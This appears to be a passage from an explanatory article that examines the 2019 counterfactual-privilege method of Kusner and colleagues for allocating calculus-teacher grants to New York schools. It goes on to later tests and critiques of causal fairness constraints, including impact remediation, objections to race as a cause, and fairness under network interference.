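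The cap also covers the 320 schools without grants, so if an allocation passes at $\tau=0.034$, according to the model no school in the city is as much as 3.4 percentage points better off than it would be with the least favourable racial make-up. That is a surprisingly small effect of race for a model whose unconstrained optimum sends nearly all the grants to majority-white schools.

### How far to trust the result

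The experiment shows that the program runs and that the cap changes which schools get the money, but it is much weaker evidence about which schools the department should fund.

The main problem is that Kusner and colleagues fitted the equation to existing schools, where calculus classes were not assigned at random. Schools with many college-bound pupils are probably more likely to offer calculus, so the estimated effect of the class would wrongly include exams those pupils would have taken anyway. The equation has no term for family income or earlier grades, which might help separate the two. If this bias is stronger at majority-white schools, it would inflate their apparent gain from a grant, which drives the unconstrained allocation. The timing also raises doubt, because many American pupils take the SAT before their final year, when calculus is usually taught.

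The optimisation also assumes that no New York school teaches calculus at the start, so schools that already teach it compete for grants as if they didn't. In slides for the 2019 conference talk, Kusner and colleagues say the money is for schools without calculus, which is the more sensible policy but not the one in the paper. If the schools with the largest predicted gains already have a calculus teacher, a real education department would have no reason to pay for another.

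A more basic problem is that the cap can allow more privilege than it appears to. When the model changes a school's racial make-up, it leaves the school's AP and IB classes and counsellors unchanged. Suppose a majority-white school has four counsellors but would have had two if its pupils were black. The imaginary all-black version still has four, so the advantage of having two more doesn't count as privilege.

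Kusner and colleagues' own rule is to leave anything that race affects out of the constraint, so by holding these features fixed they in effect assume that a school's racial make-up has no influence on its advanced classes or counsellors. That is hard to believe of American schools. In their 2021 slides, they say that economic history ties racial make-up to socio-economic status, which is a good reason to expect racial make-up to affect a school's resources too.

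The racial shares also leave out Asian pupils, of whom New York has many. Unless the other shares are rescaled to add up to 1, which the paper doesn't mention, the equation predicts less exam-taking at a school just because more of its pupils are Asian.

The objective also doesn't quite match the department's stated goal of sending more pupils to college, because it adds up percentages across schools. A 5-point rise in exam-taking at a school of 300 pupils counts as much as the same rise at a school of 3,000, although the larger school would produce ten times as many new exam-takers. Weighting each school by its enrolment would fix this without changing the method.

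Finally, the program treats the fitted numbers as exact. The main text gives neither the estimates nor their margins of error. A small error in $\alpha$ could shift many grants to different schools, and an allocation that meets a cap of 3.4 points in the model might well exceed it in practice. The benefits in the charts are the model's predictions, which Kusner and colleagues did not compare with exam-taking at any school that had received money for a calculus teacher.

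## How did later researchers use, test and criticise the paper?

In 2021 Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the paper, tested the method again with Lucius Bynum and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University. They kept the imagined policy of paying for calculus teachers, but gathered new data on 490 New York public schools for the 2017–18 school year and raised the number of grants from 25 to 100. They also broke down each school's exam-taking rate by race. About 25% of black, Hispanic and American Indian students took a college entrance exam, compared with about 40% of Asian students.

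They needed these figures for a method of their own, impact remediation, which looks for the allocation that leaves the smallest gaps between groups:

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}\in\{0,1\}^m}\ \sum_{k<k'}\left|\mu_k(\mathbf{z})-\mu_{k'}(\mathbf{z})\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{m}z^{(i)}\le b$$

Here $m$ is the number of schools, and $\mu_k$ is the model's predicted share of group $k$'s students across the city who take an exam. The seven racial groups in the data form 21 pairs. Without any new grants, the gaps add up to 1.429, an average of 6.8 percentage points per pair.

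Bynum and colleagues ran the 2019 method without a cap and with the tightest cap that any allocation could meet, $\tau=0.567$. They ran their own method with and without a rule that no group's rate may fall. The table gives the change in expected exam-taking compared with no new grants.

| | 2019 method, no cap | 2019 method, τ = 0.567 | Smallest gaps | Smallest gaps, no group harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
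| All students | +0.971% | +0.953% | +0.657% | +0.848% |
| Black | +1.21% | +1.20% | +1.76% | +1.78% |
| Hispanic | +0.72% | +0.69% | +0.24% | +0.54% |
| White | +1.48% | +1.46% | +0.42% | +0.74% |
| Asian | +0.63% | +0.63% | +0.10% | +0.11% |
| Pacific Islander | +1.64% | +1.61% | +0.16% | +1.02% |
| American Indian | +3.51% | +3.50% | +5.26% | +5.56% |
| Two or more races | +0.47% | +0.43% | −1.35% | 0 |
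| Sum of gaps (1.429 without grants) | 1.435 | 1.435 | 1.386 | 1.394 |

The 2019 method raised exam-taking the most, as expected, since it maximises the total. But the gaps between groups grew slightly, with or without the cap. White students were already ahead of Hispanic students and gained twice as much in percentage terms.

The cap didn't prevent this because it limits counterfactual privilege, which compares a school with an imagined version of itself with a different majority race. Bynum's measure compares the actual students of different groups. If a grant would help a majority-white school by the same amount whatever the race of its pupils, it adds nothing to the school's privilege, so the cap permits it. But the grant still widens the gap between white and black students.

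Minimising the gaps can harm a group that is ahead, because lowering that group's rate also narrows a gap. The allocation with the smallest gaps reduced exam-taking among students of two or more races by 1.35%. In Bynum's equations, this can happen only if the fitted effect of calculus on that group is negative at some schools. That is probably an accident of the fit, since it would be odd for a calculus teacher to discourage students from taking the SAT. The no-harm rule removes the loss and keeps nearly all of the reduction in the gaps.

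### What the rerun can't settle

All these differences are small. A 0.953% rise in a rate between 25% and 40% is 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The 2019 method widened the average gap by about 0.03 points, and impact remediation narrowed it by about 0.2. Bynum and colleagues reported no margins of error and left a rigorous sensitivity analysis to later work, so a slightly different model could change how the methods rank.

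The cap also had little effect. It reduced the gain in exam-taking by about 2%, so the rerun mostly compares maximising a total with minimising gaps. It provides little evidence about tight caps like the 0.034 that was feasible in the 2019 data. The difference may be because the rerun used seven racial groups instead of three. It therefore has to compare each school with imaginary versions whose pupils are all American Indian or all Pacific Islander. New York has hardly any schools like that, so the equation has to extrapolate far beyond the data.

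The scoring may also have put the 2019 method at a disadvantage, although that method still produced the largest total. The 2019 method's equation predicts one rate per school, so the rates for each group must come from the equations that Bynum and colleagues wrote for their own method. Those equations count existing calculus classes, so any grants that the 2019 method gave to schools that already teach calculus would add nothing to its score.

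An official who uses impact remediation does not have to choose $\tau$ but does have to choose how to divide people into groups, which also affects the result. When Bynum and colleagues split each racial group by gender, making 14 groups, the program selected a considerably different set of schools.

The two methods are compatible, and Bynum and colleagues list the cap on counterfactual privilege among the constraints their method could include. However, they didn't combine the two methods in any of their four runs. They also didn't try the parity rule or the focus on minority outcomes, which Kusner and colleagues offer as alternatives to the cap. Either alternative might have done more to narrow the gaps.

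### Can race be a cause?

To compute counterfactual privilege, an analyst has to say what would have happened to the same unit if its race had been different. Some scholars doubt that this question has a clear answer, and impact remediation was also a response to this more basic objection.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made the objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). As Bynum and colleagues explain it, a cause produces its effects over time, but some features are part of what it means to belong to a social category. For example, if a history of exclusion from good jobs and housing is part of what being black in America means, nobody can change a person's race while holding that history fixed. A causal arrow from race to that history would also be wrong, because neither comes before the other. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart add, in *The Use and Misuse of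 Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), that vague or oversimplified categories can make a counterfactual incoherent.

In the New York example, one could imagine that the pupils at a majority-white school in lower Manhattan were all black instead. It is unclear whether their parents would earn what the present parents earn, or whether the neighbourhood would have had the same decades of investment. The 2019 equation has no variables for parental income or neighbourhood investment, so the privilege it assigns to the school depends on unstated assumptions about both.

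Defenders of causal models can partly answer the objection that race can't be a cause because nobody can manipulate it, an objection based on the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can manipulate the race that a decision-maker perceives. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* gives the example of changing the name on a job application. Sen and Wasow, whose work Bynum and colleagues also summarise, recommend studying such cues. They also suggest varying one changeable component of race, such as neighbourhood, among people of the same race.

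This reply covers only part of what the cap is meant to limit. In the housing example, researchers could send employers identical applications under different names and estimate how much income a minority applicant loses to prejudiced hiring. But they would miss any disadvantage that arose before the application, such as worse schooling. Kusner and colleagues claim that experiments could in principle estimate their simpler constraint. That claim is therefore convincing for perceived race, but not for race in the full sense.

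A school's racial make-up is easier to change than a person's race, since a district can redraw catchment areas. But redrawing them would bring in different pupils with different families. An experiment that did this would measure the effect of swapping pupils, and an analyst would still have to decide how much of that effect was due to race.

Bynum and colleagues treat racial groups as partitions, meaning ways of sorting people into sets, so they don't need to calculate what would happen if a school's racial make-up changed. They fit a separate equation for each group's exam-taking and ask only how a grant would change it. A school's racial make-up still helps to predict the exam-taking rates.

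This requires a moral assumption, because their method can measure the gap between Asian and Hispanic students but not how much of it is due to race. The user has to decide beforehand that the gap is unfair. In their example of a job with too few applicants of one gender, they assume that men and women want to apply at roughly the same rate. If that were false, the method would be used to close a gap that partly reflected people's preferences. The 2019 method is meant to isolate the part of an advantage that comes from race, but it needs the disputed counterfactual to do so.

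### Do causal constraints do more harm than good?

Other critics accept the counterfactuals but object to the constraints built on them. They were mostly criticising the 2017 test, so their arguments may not all apply to the cap.

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that the 2017 test for counterfactual fairness rules out some fair predictions. For example, a transport department might measure people's driving ability to predict their accident rates and decide who gets a licence. A severe visual impairment makes people worse drivers, but it is also a disability and so a protected attribute. The prediction therefore fails the test, although most people would call it fair. Beigang proposes that a protected attribute may affect a prediction, but no more than it affects the real outcome.

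The objection also applies to the cap, but Beigang's remedy does not. If an office pays for driving lessons, sighted people will gain more from them than blind people, and a tight cap would treat the difference as privilege. Beigang's remedy uses the attribute's effect on the real outcome as the standard of fairness, but the cap limits that same effect. The cap makes more sense for race, where it is reasonable to suspect any effect, than for disability, which Kusner and colleagues also list as a protected attribute.

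Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They imagine a college with a fixed number of places. Its decision-makers all value graduates, but they differ in how much they value racial diversity, and some may be neutral about it. They prove that for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies any of several causal definitions of fairness is worse, in the view of all these decision-makers, than some policy that does not. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could always get both more graduates and more minority students by dropping the fairness rule.

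Counterfactual fairness does especially badly in this example because it forces the college to admit people by lottery. The proof starts with the applicant who has the best chance of admission. If she had been of the other race, she might have had any of the possible test scores, so her chance must equal the average chance of all the people she might have been. None of them has a better chance than she does, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance as her. The same argument, starting from someone in that group, shows that everyone in her own group has this chance too, whatever their score.

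The number of places is fixed, so a policy that admits more minority students admits fewer from the majority. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every racial group is worse off under causal fairness.

The result from Nilforoshan and colleagues doesn't cover the cap either, because they consider rules that require some kind of equality in decisions and assume that admitting one person doesn't affect another. The cap limits advantages in outcomes and allows for interference between people. The housing example also shows that their conclusion can fail for the cap. In that example, the cap gives the subsidy to the minority applicant, at a cost of \$50,000 in total income. An official who thought that helping the minority applicant was worth an extra \$60,000 would make the same choice without any cap, so not everyone would consider that choice worse.

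Still, the cap can cause the kind of harm they describe. Suppose there is money for one grant and two mostly black schools want it. A grant to the first would raise exam-taking by 10 percentage points there and by 6 points at a white school next door, whose pupils could join the class. If the neighbour's pupils had been black, they would have gained only 1 point. The grant would therefore give the white school a privilege of 5 points, so a cap of 3.4 points rules it out. The money goes to the second school, which has no neighbours and gains 4 points.

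If the schools are the same size, the cap reduces both the total number of students who take the exam and the number of black students who take it. Any official who wants to raise either number would prefer the allocation that the cap forbids. The cap applies to schools without grants as well as those with them, so it can block help to a disadvantaged school because an advantaged neighbour would also benefit.

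### Later work on fairness and interference

Several groups have since studied fairness among people who affect one another. In *Your Neighbor Matters*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider online loans between individuals, where a lender may judge applicants partly by the people they are connected to. They require a decision to stay the same if the applicant's protected attribute changes, and also if only those people's attributes change.

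The 2019 cap has no counterpart to the second requirement, because its counterfactual changes only one unit's race. If people do better because their neighbours are white, the cap doesn't count this as privilege.

In *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change everyone's protected attribute at once. They call a classifier fair if its average prediction would be the same whether the whole network belonged to one group or to the other. To test their method, they added artificial connections to real credit records so that they knew the true effect. In one dataset, the attribute's true effect on an ordinary classifier's predictions was 0.688. Their method estimated 0.672, while a causal measure that ignores connections gave 0.046. The size of this error depends on how they built the data, but the result shows that an analyst who ignores the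 network can miss most of the effect.

The later work closest in purpose is *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* by Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026). They ask which American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, using data on 459 plants and the health records of more than 2 million people. As in the 2019 paper, the budget is limited and an intervention in one place affects people elsewhere.

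Kim and colleagues first keep only the policies under which neither poor nor better-off communities could gain without the other losing. From these they choose the one with the smallest difference in benefit between the two groups. This order would avoid the bad choice in the example of the two black schools. They found that fairness was expensive. A policy that maximised total benefit could spend 20% of the cost of fitting every plant, but a fair policy that left the better-off communities with at least as much benefit needed at least 30%.

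Kim and colleagues also handle interference differently. The 2019 program uses a table of every combination of interventions, which would be impossibly large here because a plant can affect communities hundreds of miles away. They assume instead that the effects of different plants add up. This assumption is reasonable for pollution but wrong for calculus classes, because a second class nearby adds little.

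None of these three papers cites the 2019 paper, so they are parallel work. Yang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues do cite the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, but Kim and colleagues do not. Kim and colleagues name only Yang's paper as earlier research on fairness with interference, although Kusner and colleagues had combined fairness, interference and a budget five years before Yang's.

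*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) measures privilege as the prediction a person gets in the real world minus the prediction they would get in a world where the protected attribute had no effect. This is close to counterfactual privilege, but *Privilege Scores* too cites only the 2017 paper. It adds confidence intervals and a breakdown by cause, which the 2019 method lacks. In data on American law students, being black lowered the predicted chance of passing the bar exam by 15 percentage points on average, and 11 of those points came through scores on the law school admission test. With a similar breakdown for New York schools, an official could judge whether to spend the money on something other than calculus.

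Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise list the 2017 paper, but not the 2019 one, among 15 works that propose causal definitions of fairness. The cap, which limits the effect of a protected attribute on an outcome that follows the decision, does not obviously fit either of their two families of definitions.
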